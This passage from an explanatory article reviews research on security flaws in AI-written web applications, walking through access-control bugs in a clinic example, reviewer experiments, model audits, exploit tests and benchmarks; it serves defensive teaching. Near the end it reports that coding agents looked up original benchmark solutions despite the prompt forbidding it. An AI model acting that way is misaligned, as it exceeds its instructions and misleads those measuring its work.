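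The models' functions were also only about half as long. Improta and colleagues think this is because the models leave out code such as error handling and input validation, which would fit the pattern of unstated rules. However, the human programmers knew the rest of the project, while the models saw only a description of what the function should do. A coding agent that can read the surrounding files might leave out less.

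The researchers also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of the tasks. Scanners reported security problems in about a third of its answers. They had chosen these tasks because earlier code for them was unusually prone to problems, so the result shows that the newer model still makes such mistakes, but not how often it makes them in ordinary work.

Results are more favourable for changes to established projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project's code) from five coding agents and from people. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and the agents are identified by product, not by underlying model. Text patterns for eight kinds of security problem matched 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Hard-coded credentials were less common in the agents' code (0.9%) than in people's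 (2.2%).

The rate varied widely by product. It was 1.6% for Cursor, 2.5% for OpenAI's Codex and 9.5% for Claude Code. Claude Code's figure comes from only 241 pull requests. These were also much larger than people's, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52, so each had more room for a problem. When Kraishan compared changes of similar size, agents had a lower density of problems than people only among the largest changes. The projects all had more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and the people directing the agents may have given them limited, well-specified tasks. Vibe-coded applications usually don't start from a popular project or from tasks like these.

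*AI Code in the Wild (2025)* attributes more than 75% of the vulnerabilities it examined to people. Comparing people with AI also requires knowing how much of the code each wrote. If AI had written 10% of the code and introduced 20% of the vulnerabilities, it would have introduced them at more than twice the rate people did for the same amount of code, even though people would have introduced most of the total.

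Older experiments disagree as well. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) summarizes three. Perry and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference in tasks that involved low-level C. Asare and colleagues found that models performed about as well as human developers. Morkonda and colleagues also tested seven tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, and found critical or high-severity flaws in the vast majority of the code. But their prompts came from a collection other researchers had designed to provoke such flaws, and these models are now several generations old.

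The comparisons by Improta and by Kraishan disagree, but both rely on tools that match known patterns in code, so neither shows whether models omit ownership checks more often than people do. A direct test would give agents and developers the same specification and run the same exploit tests on the code each produced.

Such a test would still compare only first drafts. Deng and colleagues point out that conventional teams also forget plans and write temporary code, but their requirement checks, code review and release procedures can catch the results. Half of the applications in their corpus went from first commit to last in just over eight days, and many of the owners probably couldn't have reviewed the code. Some of the difference between vibe-coded applications and others may therefore come from how little anyone checks the code, rather than from how models write it.

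## What reviewers look for and what they miss

A reviewer who reads an application from top to bottom will see the checks it contains, but may not notice the ones it lacks. It works better to start from what the application should refuse:

1. Write down who may do what.
2. List every entry point, meaning every way a request can reach the application or its data.
3. Trace each entry point to its enforcement point.
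4. Ask what happens there when something errors or is missing.
5. Look for a second route to the same data.

### The procedure applied to one route

Suppose the clinic lets patients download letters from their doctors, and an agent writes this route:

```js
app.get('/letters/:id', requireAuth, async (req, res) => {
  const letter = await db.letters.findOne({
    id: req.params.id,
    patientId: req.user.id
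  })
  if (!letter) return res.sendStatus(404)
  res.redirect(`https://files.clinic.example/letters/${letter.id}.pdf`)
})
```

The check looks sound. Visitors have to log in, the query includes an ownership condition, and the patient's identity comes from the login session. Patient A can open her own letter, letter 7, and patient B gets a 404 error if she requests it, so both a feature test and an exploit test pass.

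The reviewer begins by asking the clinic's manager who may read a letter. The answer fits in a small table:

| | Signed letter | Unsigned draft |
|---|---|---|
| The patient it concerns | allow | deny |
| The doctor who wrote it | allow | allow |
| Anyone else | deny | deny |

The route never checks whether the doctor has signed the letter, so A can read a draft that mentions a diagnosis her doctor later ruled out. It also denies the doctor access, which is a problem unless doctors have a separate route. A reviewer needs to compare the code with the table to see either problem.

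Three small experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) suggest that language models need such a table too. In each, models reviewed five Python functions with one planted bug apiece. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how easily the intended rule could be inferred from the code. One function used an interpolation method that broke an unstated convention. All five reviews of it criticized something else and declared the implementation correct. The tests were contrived, but the result is to be expected when the flaw is a conflict between the code and an unwritten policy.

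Next, the reviewer lists the entry points. A search for `app.get` and `app.post` finds the ordinary routes, but the list should also include WebSocket handlers, any database address that browsers can query, and the server that stores the PDF files. Tracing a request to `/letters/7` shows that `requireAuth` runs first and then the ownership condition, both before the server sends anything.

If the database fails, `findOne` throws an error and the server sends no letter, so the route fails closed. A missing user ID could do more harm. Suppose staff can also log in, but their sessions store their ID as `staffId`, which leaves `req.user.id` undefined. Some database libraries ignore a condition whose value is undefined. The query would then match letter 7 regardless of which patient it belongs to, and a receptionist could read any patient's letters. The route should refuse the request if `req.user.id`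 is missing.

The worst flaw is in the last step. After checking that A owns the letter, the server sends her browser to `https://files.clinic.example/letters/7.pdf`. If the file server has no check of its own, anyone can open that address without logging in, or change the 7 to an 8 to open another letter, because the ownership check protects only the redirect. The clinic's server could instead read the file and send it to her directly, or issue a signed address that expires after a minute.

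Duarte and colleagues argue that a model can do much of this reading. Their tool infers from the application's code what each route is meant to guarantee, then checks whether the route does, so a reviewer only has to check a specific claim. This should work well when most of the code follows the rule. If every other route for letters tests for a signature, the one that doesn't will stand out. But if no route tests for it, nothing in the code shows that drafts are private, and somebody still has to ask the manager. Duarte and colleagues treat the tool's findings as candidates until experts have reviewed them.

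### What the changed lines leave out

In established projects, reviewers usually read a diff, a display of the lines that a change adds or removes, with a few unchanged lines around them. Suppose the clinic hires its first receptionist, and an agent proposes this change:

```diff
- const ROLES = ['patient', 'doctor']
+ const ROLES = ['patient', 'doctor', 'receptionist']
```

It looks harmless. But another file, which the change doesn't touch, contains this:

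```js
if (req.user.role === 'patient') return refuse()
showPrivateNotes()
```

When a programmer wrote those lines, only doctors could get past the check, but now receptionists can too. The diff contains the change that let receptionists through, but not the existing code that makes this change a flaw.

Diffs also don't show when an agent has applied a safeguard too narrowly. In one application that Deng and colleagues audited, an agent added an API-key check but left 11 older routes open. The problem is slightly easier to spot when an agent adds an unprotected route to an application whose other routes have a check, because the new route is in the diff. The reviewer still has to know about the other routes to notice that the check is missing.

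A reviewer can compensate by searching the whole project. When a change adds a check, the reviewer should look for other code that touches the same data, and when it adds a role, for every comparison that involves roles. This takes time, and agents produce a lot of code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers on how they work with coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Large or multi-file changes were difficult to review for 55%, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. Only 56% said they inspected diffs when reviewing an agent's work, while 63% said they compared the result with the requirements, which is closer to the first step of the procedure above.

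### Experiments on human reviewers

Early experiments on AI and security mostly studied people writing code. In a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants, those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. The assistant used OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which is long obsolete. Later results have been mixed. According to *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Asare and colleagues found in a study of 25 people that GitHub's Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems. Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT rigged to recommend MD5, an outdated hash function, and found that warnings did not overcome participants' over-reliance on ChatGPT.

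More recent experiments have tested whether reviewers judge code differently when they believe a model wrote it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) and *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with professionals. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three other experiments, led by Singh, Huang and Tang.

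| Experiment | Participants | Task | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and colleagues | 447 Microsoft engineers | Rate four pieces of code | None detected |
| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | Accept or reject a revision | None detected |
| Huang and colleagues | 37 students | Accept or reject pull requests | Slightly fewer accepted |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | Review four Python files | More time on labelled code |
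| Tang and colleagues | 28 students | Check and repair generated code | More checking, better performance |

The two largest experiments found no effect from disclosing AI use. In the one at Microsoft, each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, while the researchers randomly varied whether the commit message disclosed AI use and whether the code was attributed to a junior or a principal engineer. Disclosing AI use made no detectable difference to any rating, but reviewers gave code attributed to a junior engineer lower ratings for quality, readability and security. Butler and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance and treat the security rating as a secondary outcome, so the security result needs repeating. It does suggest that reviewers' sense of how secure code is can depend on the author's stated seniority.

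The lack of an AI effect may not apply everywhere, since almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. The researchers also didn't check whether each participant had noticed the disclosure. At least some had, since about 12% of the written feedback on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 3% of the feedback on the other code.

Khojah and colleagues measured attention more directly, with an eye tracker. All the code came from open-source projects and predated ChatGPT and Copilot, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and displayed a prompt that had supposedly produced them. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex passages, but the distance their eyes jumped between points suggests that they did not read it in finer detail. In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants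 said they had applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code, and 14 said they had used the prompt. A prompt can help a reviewer work out what the code should do, but prompts for vibe-coded applications often omit what it should refuse.

Singh found that participants were more likely to accept incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, regardless of its label. This may be the most useful result for security. If it also holds for permission checks, keeping changes small and simple would help reviewers more than telling them which changes a model wrote.

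None of the five experiments set out to measure how often people find security flaws in AI-written code. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in their files but chose not to score whether participants noticed them. Butler and colleagues planted eight bugs across three of their four pieces of code, but recorded ratings and the number of comments instead of which bugs reviewers caught. Comments were optional at first, and some engineers left none even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers required later participants to leave at least one.

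### Pull requests opened by agents

Developers say they review agents' code more strictly than people's. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% required more evidence before approving them. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% would block a human-written one.

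They also relied on different evidence. For AI-written changes, 55% considered their own reasoning through the critical cases sufficient, compared with 29% for human-written changes, and fewer considered test coverage sufficient. This makes sense when the same agent may have written both the code and its tests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that respondents were less willing to accept AI-generated revisions without further explanation, even when the automated tests had passed. The difference was largest for refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does. There, 146 respondents rated the AI-generated revision lower and 21 rated it higher. But respondents always answered the question about AI after the one about people, and it asked specifically about additional human explanation. The paper therefore treats the differences as upper bounds on the effect of authorship.

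Records of actual reviews show a smaller gap. According to *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's, after similar review times. Most rejections were for project reasons, such as another developer having already made the change, rather than flaws in the code. Most accepted pull requests of both kinds were merged without revision. Rahman and colleagues also cite studies of code repositories in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review. The surveys and the records cover different people and projects, so comparing them doesn't prove that developers exaggerate how strict they are, but the records are better evidence of how much scrutiny the code gets.

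Two studies examined agents' security-related pull requests. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) identified 1,293 such pull requests among 33,596, and found that projects merged 68% of the Python ones and 57% of the TypeScript ones. Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, identified 675 in a collection of about the same size, so the count depends heavily on what "security-related" means. They found that some of these pull requests introduced new weaknesses, including injection flaws and path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. The quality of the agent's commit messages had little effect on whether a project accepted the change.

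A merge rate cannot show whether reviewers caught the flaws. A project that rejected 43% of its security changes might have rejected all the dangerous ones, or it might have rejected those that were too long and merged the rest. Somebody would have to audit both the merged and the rejected changes to find out.

### From 11,150 reports to 1,186 flaws

Models can read far more code than people can, but they also report many duplicates and false alarms. Deng and colleagues found this in their study of 200 live vibe-coded applications. They audited each application four times, using two agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5.3-Codex, and giving each agent two different sets of security instructions. The audits used 2.85 billion tokens (the units of text that models process) and about 128 hours of computing time.

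| Stage | Remaining | Per application |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the four audits | 11,150 | 55.8 |
| After merging duplicates and excluding flaws that AI had not introduced | 2,125 | 10.6 |
| After an agent tried to confirm each one | 1,287 | 6.4 |
| After two authors confirmed each one | 1,186 | 5.9 |

The biggest drop is mostly due to repetition, since four audits of the same code often describe the same flaw in different words. But overlap between audits can't explain the whole drop. Even if every audit had reported all 2,125 flaws once, that would account for only 8,500 reports. At least 2,650 other reports must have either repeated a flaw from the same audit or described a flaw that AI had not introduced.

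Next, the researchers built a validation agent that traced whether user input could reach the vulnerable code, looked for other protections along the way, and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site. It discarded 838 candidates, or 39%. Two authors with security expertise then independently examined the rest and kept a candidate only if both considered it exploitable, which removed another 101. In total, about 44% of the distinct candidates were rejected, so an owner who acted on every finding from such an audit would waste much effort.

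The two authors' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. The formula for kappa uses the observed rate of agreement, p_o, and the rate expected by chance, p_e:

```
kappa = (p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)
```

Chance agreement matters because the authors confirmed 92% of the candidates. Two people who each confirmed 92% at random would agree about 86% of the time. If the reported kappa refers to the decision on whether a flaw was exploitable, and both authors confirmed about 92%, they must have agreed on roughly 98% of candidates and disagreed on about 24. That is close agreement, but both had read the same audit report and could have shared its mistakes.

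Agreement on the candidates also can't reveal flaws that the audits missed. To look for those, two security researchers who had not helped design the method examined a random sample of 20 applications without seeing its reports. They found no flaws that it had missed. Deng and colleagues used the "rule of three" to estimate a miss rate below 15%. Under this rule, if an event occurs in none of n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, which here is 3/20. For example, if 14% of applications contained a missed flaw that the two researchers could find, the chance of seeing none in 20 would be 0.86^20, or about 5%.

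The limit allows for up to 30 of the 200 applications to contain flaws the method missed, but it doesn't cap the number of flaws in each. It also covers only flaws that these two researchers would have noticed. Deng and colleagues don't report how many of the known flaws the two found on their own, which would have been a rare measurement of how well people find such flaws.

In a further check, the method found 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure application that OWASP publishes for training. Solutions to Juice Shop's exercises are widely available online, so the models had probably seen many of them. Some of the vulnerabilities became public only after the models were trained, which makes the result more convincing, but the method would probably perform worse on unfamiliar code.

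### Models as reviewers

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested models on vulnerabilities that nobody had published. Their target was a real application of about 150 files that passes requests to language models. They tested 24 configurations, each a model together with the program that runs it, and ran each one twice. A simple scanner picked out suspicious files, the model investigated them, and then the same model reviewed its own findings in a new session. Other models and working attacks later confirmed or rejected what remained. Between them, the 24 configurations found 265 distinct security flaws. A selection of the results shows how widely they varied:

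| Model | Flaws found per run | Share of the 265 | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121.0 | 46% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 40% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 | 36% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 29% | 15.8% |
| Minimax-M3 | 69.5 | 26% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 50.0 | 19% | 5.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.0 | 8% | 20.8% |

"False reports" is the share of a model's final security findings that later review rejected or couldn't confirm. For Minimax-M3, it was about one in three.

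The best configuration, GLM-5.3, found only 160 of the 265 flaws (60.4%) in its two runs combined. Thirty-eight of the flaws were found by only one model each, and a single run typically found 68% to 91% of the flaws that the same model found in two runs. Shares of the 265 overstate how much the models find, because the total includes only flaws that at least one of them found. An owner should therefore run more than one model, more than once, and not take a clean report as proof of safety.

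Luna did better than Sol as a reviewer here, though it also made more false reports. Sol is the stronger model and repeated fewer mistakes when Deng and colleagues had both write code, so a model that writes safer code may not be the better reviewer.

A reviewer that keeps its rate of false reports low can also discard real flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde examined 1,232 findings that the models had rejected in their own reviews, and 680 were correct. Some of these repeated findings that the model had kept. With duplicates removed, the models had rejected 455 genuine discoveries, about a tenth of their total. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which had the lowest rate of false reports, lost 23% of its genuine discoveries this way. If the validation agent in the study of vibe-coded applications also lost a tenth, the total of 1,186 would be about 130 too low. However, that agent could test its conclusions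 on live sites, so it may have done better.

Detailed instructions helped some models find many more flaws. GLM-5.1 found 30.5 flaws per run with a one-paragraph request to look for vulnerabilities and 71.5 with a detailed prompt. GPT-5.5 rose only from 80 to 86.5. Under the heading "has auth, wrong auth", the detailed prompt lists ID numbers taken from the user, code that checks for a login but not for ownership, and inverted permission checks.

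Galea Curmi and Wilde also gave four models a map of the code's entry points and function calls, which resembles the second and third steps of the review procedure. Adding the map to the detailed prompt helped only the smallest model, Gemma, while the other three found fewer flaws. The paper's main reported gains, of up to 86% in a severity-weighted score, come from comparing the short prompt alone with the detailed prompt and map together, so they don't show that the map itself helps. Results could also shift by a third between identical runs.

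The study covered one application, and only 25 of its 265 flaws were authentication or authorization failures. It is therefore better evidence of how well models review security in general than of how well they notice a missing ownership check.

Reviewing a single change seems to be easier. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested agents on 265 changes that had each introduced a known vulnerability. Grok 4.6 found 207 (78.1%), and between them the agents found 242 (91.3%). Every change in the test contained a flaw, whereas a reviewer of ordinary pull requests has to find the few dangerous ones among many that are safe.

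Models can also recognize many of their own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to review 89 pieces of their own code for security vulnerabilities. A theorem prover had shown that every piece was vulnerable, and the models identified 70 of them (78.7%). The experiment included no safe code, so it didn't measure how often the models raise false alarms.

This seems to conflict with the replays by Deng and colleagues, in which asking the agent to review its changes barely reduced the number of vulnerabilities. The wording may explain the difference. "Review your changes" doesn't mention security, and an agent that has just built a feature may check only that the feature works. Starting a separate session and asking the same model to look for security flaws would probably work better.

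The search itself is cheap. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $0.11 for each confirmed flaw and Claude Opus 5 about $1.34, not counting the work of independent confirmation. The owner of a vibe-coded application may be unable to tell which reports are true by reading the code. They can instead ask the model for the exact request that would exploit each flaw and send it to a test copy of the application. For the clinic's letters, that means opening a letter's PDF address in a browser that isn't logged in and seeing whether the letter appears.

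## What tests and scanners can show

Opening a letter's address in a browser that isn't logged in is an exploit test done by hand. An automated test can repeat the request after every change to the code, and the application's owner can understand the result without reading code, because it shows whether the letter appeared. But each test covers only a request that somebody thought of. Scanners take little effort to run because nobody has to think of the request first, but they mostly look for problems that are the same in every application.

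### Six requests, six tests

The clinic's policy for appointments converts directly into tests. Below, `send` makes a request as the given person, and `res.ok` is true if the server reports success:

```js
const cases = [
  [visitor,  'GET',    'deny'],
  [visitor,  'DELETE', 'deny'],
  [patientA, 'GET',    'allow'],
  [patientA, 'DELETE', 'allow'],
  [patientB, 'GET',    'deny'],
  [patientB, 'DELETE', 'deny']
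]

for (const [who, method, expected] of cases) {
  test(`${who.name} ${method}: ${expected}`, async () => {
    const appt = await createAppointment({ patient: patientA })
    const res = await send(who, method, `/appointments/${appt.id}`)
    assert.equal(res.ok ? 'allow' : 'deny', expected)
  })
}
```

Each test creates its own appointment. If all six tests shared one, A's cancellation would delete it, and B's requests would then fail even on a server that never checks ownership.

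| Test | Login check alone | Deny everyone | Ownership check on reading only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor reads | pass | pass | pass |
| Visitor cancels | pass | pass | pass |
| A reads | pass | **fail** | pass |
| A cancels | pass | **fail** | pass |
| B reads | **fail** | pass | pass |
| B cancels | **fail** | pass | **fail** |

The login check and the deny-everyone check each pass four of the six tests, so the owner has to look at which tests failed to tell a leak from an outage. Only the two feature tests, which run as A, catch the deny-everyone check. The other four are exploit tests. The two run as a visitor pass in every column. Only the tests run as B catch the login check, and only "B cancels" catches the half-finished repair.

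Scanners, including dynamic ones, do worse on both faults. Dynamic scanners send prepared requests to a running application and check the responses for signs of a problem.

| Method | What it observes | Login check alone | Deny everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature test | Whether a permitted request succeeds | misses it | catches it |
| Exploit test | Whether a forbidden request succeeds | catches it if run as B | misses it |
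| Static scanner | Known patterns in the source code | usually misses it | misses it |
| Dynamic scanner | Responses to prepared requests | usually misses it | misses it |

A dynamic scanner could catch B's access to A's data if it had logins for two patients. It would repeat A's requests as B and check whether the responses looked alike. Liu and colleagues consider such comparisons brittle because they depend on a fixed similarity threshold. Comparisons also work badly for requests that change data, since the response to a cancellation may show little about what happened in the database. A match isn't always a leak, because some pages, such as opening hours, should look the same to both patients.

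### Proving that a request got through

The six tests rely on whether the server reports success, which doesn't always show whether it blocked the request. Many sites answer an anonymous request by redirecting it to the login page. If the test program follows the redirect, the login page loads successfully and the test wrongly records that the visitor got in. A route might also cancel the appointment and then crash while sending a confirmation email. The server then reports an error, and the test counts the request as refused even though the appointment was cancelled.

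For BAC-Bench, their collection of 46 access-control flaws, Liu and colleagues built tests that look for the effect of an attack. To test reading, they plant a long random marker in the victim's data and check whether the attacker's response contains it. For the clinic, that could look like this:

```js
const marker = crypto.randomUUID()
const appt = await createAppointment({ patient: patientA, reason: marker })
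const url = `/appointments/${appt.id}`

const toB = await (await send(patientB, 'GET', url)).text()
assert(!toB.includes(marker))      // exploit test

const toA = await (await send(patientA, 'GET', url)).text()
assert(toA.includes(marker))       // feature test
```

Nobody could guess the marker, so if B receives it, she has read A's data. If she doesn't receive it, that is weaker evidence that A's data is protected, because the page might leave out the reason for the visit but still show her the date and the doctor's name. Running the same request as A helps by confirming that the page shows the marker to someone allowed to see it.

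For changes to data, the tests inspect the database. The attacker tries to write a marker into the victim's record, and the test then looks up that record directly. It also reads the record back through the application as the victim, to confirm that the change is visible there. In the clinic's case, the test would send B's cancellation and check that the appointment still exists:

```js
await send(patientB, 'DELETE', url)
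assert(await db.appointments.findById(appt.id))
```

Liu and colleagues pair every attack with a test of legitimate use, to catch patches that deny everyone access. They wrote new tests for this because a project's own tests rarely cover the route, operation and role involved in a particular flaw. Each pair still covers only the people it includes, so the tests above would pass if a patch let A read her appointment but locked out her doctor.

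The tests must also give the same result every time, in any order. Each destructive test in BAC-Bench therefore creates the data it will attack and restores the original state afterwards. Before using any test, the researchers confirmed that both the attack and the legitimate request worked on the unpatched application. This guards against an exploit test that passes because of a typo in the address.

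A test can also be too strict about how the application defends itself. The clinic's corrected lookup returns a 404 error to B, so a test that requires a 403 would reject a sound repair. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated security tests that check only whether the attack worked, so a redirect and a refusal both count as defences. These tests wrongly rejected secure code at an 83% lower rate than tests written by people for the same projects. The generated tests also do not count a failed connection or a missing software package as evidence about security.

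The opposite mistake is to accept code that only appears to have a safeguard. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that many security tests in a collection they had planned to reuse searched the source code for particular text, so a program could sometimes pass by including the right comment. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program, then checked them on vulnerable code with the fix pasted in as comments, which a sound test must reject.

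A failed exploit test proves that the application has a vulnerability, but even a careful set of tests can't try every malicious request. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) therefore treats the pass rate as an upper bound on security.

### Two agents, two frameworks and 33 tests

Ong and Vikati applied most of these methods to the same set of applications in their experiment for Amplifying, the one in which Codex twice wrote its own login-token code. They used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Each agent built a service for managing data-processing jobs from six prompts, which covered login, file uploads, search, administration, signed messages from an outside service, and release settings. Each agent built the service three times with FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times with Next.js, a JavaScript framework, for a total of 12 sessions.

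The prompts stated many rules that a vibe coder might leave out. For example, they required that users see only their own jobs, that only administrators be able to open the administrative routes, and that the application refuse to start without a `JWT_SECRET`. The researchers ran 33 automated tests against each finished application, 25 for stated requirements and eight for protections that the prompts never mentioned.

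| Stated requirements met | FastAPI, three runs | Next.js, three runs | Next.js average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 96%, 96%, 96% | 60%, 92%, 68% | 73% |
| Codex | 92%, 92%, 92% | 56%, 88%, 80% | 75% |

The framework made far more difference than the agent. FastAPI applications can use ready-made components to validate input, receive uploaded files and control which other websites may call the server. Next.js has no built-in equivalent for some of this work, so the agents wrote more of it themselves. In two of its three Next.js sessions, Claude Code wrote an upload route that accepted an `.exe` file, although the prompt said to accept only `.csv` and `.json`. Some Next.js runs also failed tests of administrator access or signatures on messages from outside.

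Ong and Vikati put the gap between FastAPI and Next.js at 23 points. They trace about half of it to six tests that FastAPI's components handled automatically, and attribute the rest to the agents writing weaker code. The 23-point figure matches Claude Code's averages, but Codex's differ by only 17 points. The two projects were also in different languages, so a different FastAPI or Next.js project might have produced a different gap. Still, the result supports the simple precaution of choosing a framework whose standard components handle security automatically and telling the agent to use them.

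Three runs per pairing are too few for finer comparisons. On Next.js, each agent's best and worst runs differed by 32 points, or eight tests, so the two-point difference between the agents' averages could easily be chance. The scores also count every test equally, so a run lost as much for returning an error in the wrong format as for letting ordinary users into the administrative routes.

Claude Code and Codex differ by only one test on FastAPI, and the report explains the difference inconsistently. All six FastAPI applications failed to enforce the prompt's limit of 100 search results per page. According to one passage, Codex also failed a test because it hashed passwords with PBKDF2, while Claude Code used bcrypt. But according to the section on limitations, the test accepts PBKDF2 with enough iterations, and Codex's version passed. If so, either Codex should have scored 96% or it failed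 another test that the report doesn't identify. Both hashing methods are sound, so the four-point difference is not evidence that Claude Code is safer. The report's table of sessions also marks all six Next.js sessions as failing on function without explaining why, and its list of token libraries doesn't match the text.

These inconsistencies don't affect the clearest finding, that the agents added little protection beyond what was requested. Claude Code passed 41.7% of the eight extra tests, and Codex passed 39.6%.

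| Protection not mentioned in the prompts | Sessions that had it |
|---|---|
| Hides whether an email address has an account | 12 of 12 |
| Blocks file paths that lead outside the upload folder | 12 of 12 |
| Handles negative page numbers | 12 of 12 |
| Rejects weak passwords | 3 of 12 |
| Limits repeated login attempts | 0 of 12 |
| Sends three standard security headers | 0 of 12 |

To test for a login limit, the researchers sent 20 wrong passwords in quick succession, and none of the 12 applications slowed them down.

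#### What the scanners found

Ong and Vikati ran two static scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, and two dependency scanners, pip-audit and npm audit, on the applications. A dependency scanner checks the packages an application installs against a list of versions known to be vulnerable. These tools reported nothing in any of the 12 sessions.

The exploit tests found upload routes that accepted programs, but the scanners didn't flag them. This isn't surprising, because accepting an `.exe` file is wrong only if a rule forbids it, and that rule was in the prompt, which the scanners don't read. Dependency scanners don't examine the agent's own code, but they are still worth running because an application with perfect permission checks can install a package with a known vulnerability.

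The researchers ran Nuclei, a dynamic scanner, only on the FastAPI applications, which had failed far fewer exploit tests than the Next.js ones. It found only the name of the server software. When the researchers examined the same applications by hand, they found that both agents had left a complete description of the service's 15 addresses open to the public. Codex had also published a page for trying the addresses out. The description and the page don't give an attacker any data directly, but they make it easier to look for an address with a missing check.

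Scanners can also report problems that don't exist. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of the code that Semgrep had flagged in C and C++ programs written by AI agents. About 11% was vulnerable, 39% could be dangerous under particular conditions, and half was harmless. Semgrep's findings were more accurate in the web applications that Kordonsky and colleagues studied. An owner therefore can't tell from the number of findings how serious they are.

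### Benchmarks that test function and security together

Even a program that does nothing passes every exploit test, so researchers who compare coding agents increasingly count a solution as a success only if it passes both feature tests and security tests. The gap between that score and the score on feature tests alone shows how much working code is insecure.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features of open-source Python projects. Each feature once had a vulnerability that someone later fixed. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again from a description, and ran tests taken from the project. They included a feature only if its vulnerable version passed the feature tests but failed the security tests, and its fixed version passed both.

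Chen and colleagues used 105 tasks in C and C++, all involving flaws that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. They started each task from the moment a programmer introduced the flaw. The benchmark by Wu and colleagues is the newest and broadest, with 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. Each vulnerability appears as three tasks for the agent: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project.

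| Benchmark | System | Works | Works and passes security checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| SecureVibeBench | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |

The first two rows show models from 2025. Wu and colleagues tested six newer models, whose combined scores ranged from 16.4% to 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. The rows are hard to compare because the tasks differ, but in the newest benchmark every model shows a wide gap between how many solutions worked and how many also passed the security tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, only about 28% of working solutions also passed.

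Every task comes from code where a vulnerability had already occurred, and Wu and colleagues favoured larger projects and more extensive fixes when they selected public cases, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of ordinary features are insecure. The gap is smaller on easier tasks. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) gave three agents small Python tasks that also targeted known weaknesses, and about 80% of the agents' working code passed the security tests.

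Copying also makes the scores harder to interpret. When security experts read 20 failed attempts from each of Wu's models, they found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's published code from memory, including its vulnerability. On SusVibes, Wang and colleagues found that agents looked up the original solution in 16% of 5,174 runs, mostly in the project's saved history, although the prompt had forbidden it. The version an agent found could have contained the flaw or the fix, so the effect on the scores is unclear.

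The results by type of flaw are more useful for judging safeguards. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks both worked and passed the security tests. The figure was 18.3% for access-control tasks and 0.7% for tasks where the danger was revealing private information. Wu and colleagues explain that a careful programmer checks the length of a list as part of writing good code, but nothing in the code shows which data a page should withhold. Similarly, nothing in the clinic's code shows that its doctors' notes are private.

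A reminder to write secure code helps some models a lot. Wu and colleagues repeated the tasks with an added sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its score for function alone fell by 1.5 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's combined score rose by 1.1 points. Scores for revealing private information stayed near the bottom, which suggests that a general request for security doesn't replace stating who may see what.

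Security advice reduced the share of working solutions more with the older models in SusVibes. The main runs already included a general security reminder. When Zhao and colleagues also asked Claude 4 Sonnet to identify likely weaknesses before writing any code, its combined score rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share of solutions that worked fell from 57% to 50%. Security tests alone would not have shown that drop.

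### Tests written by the model

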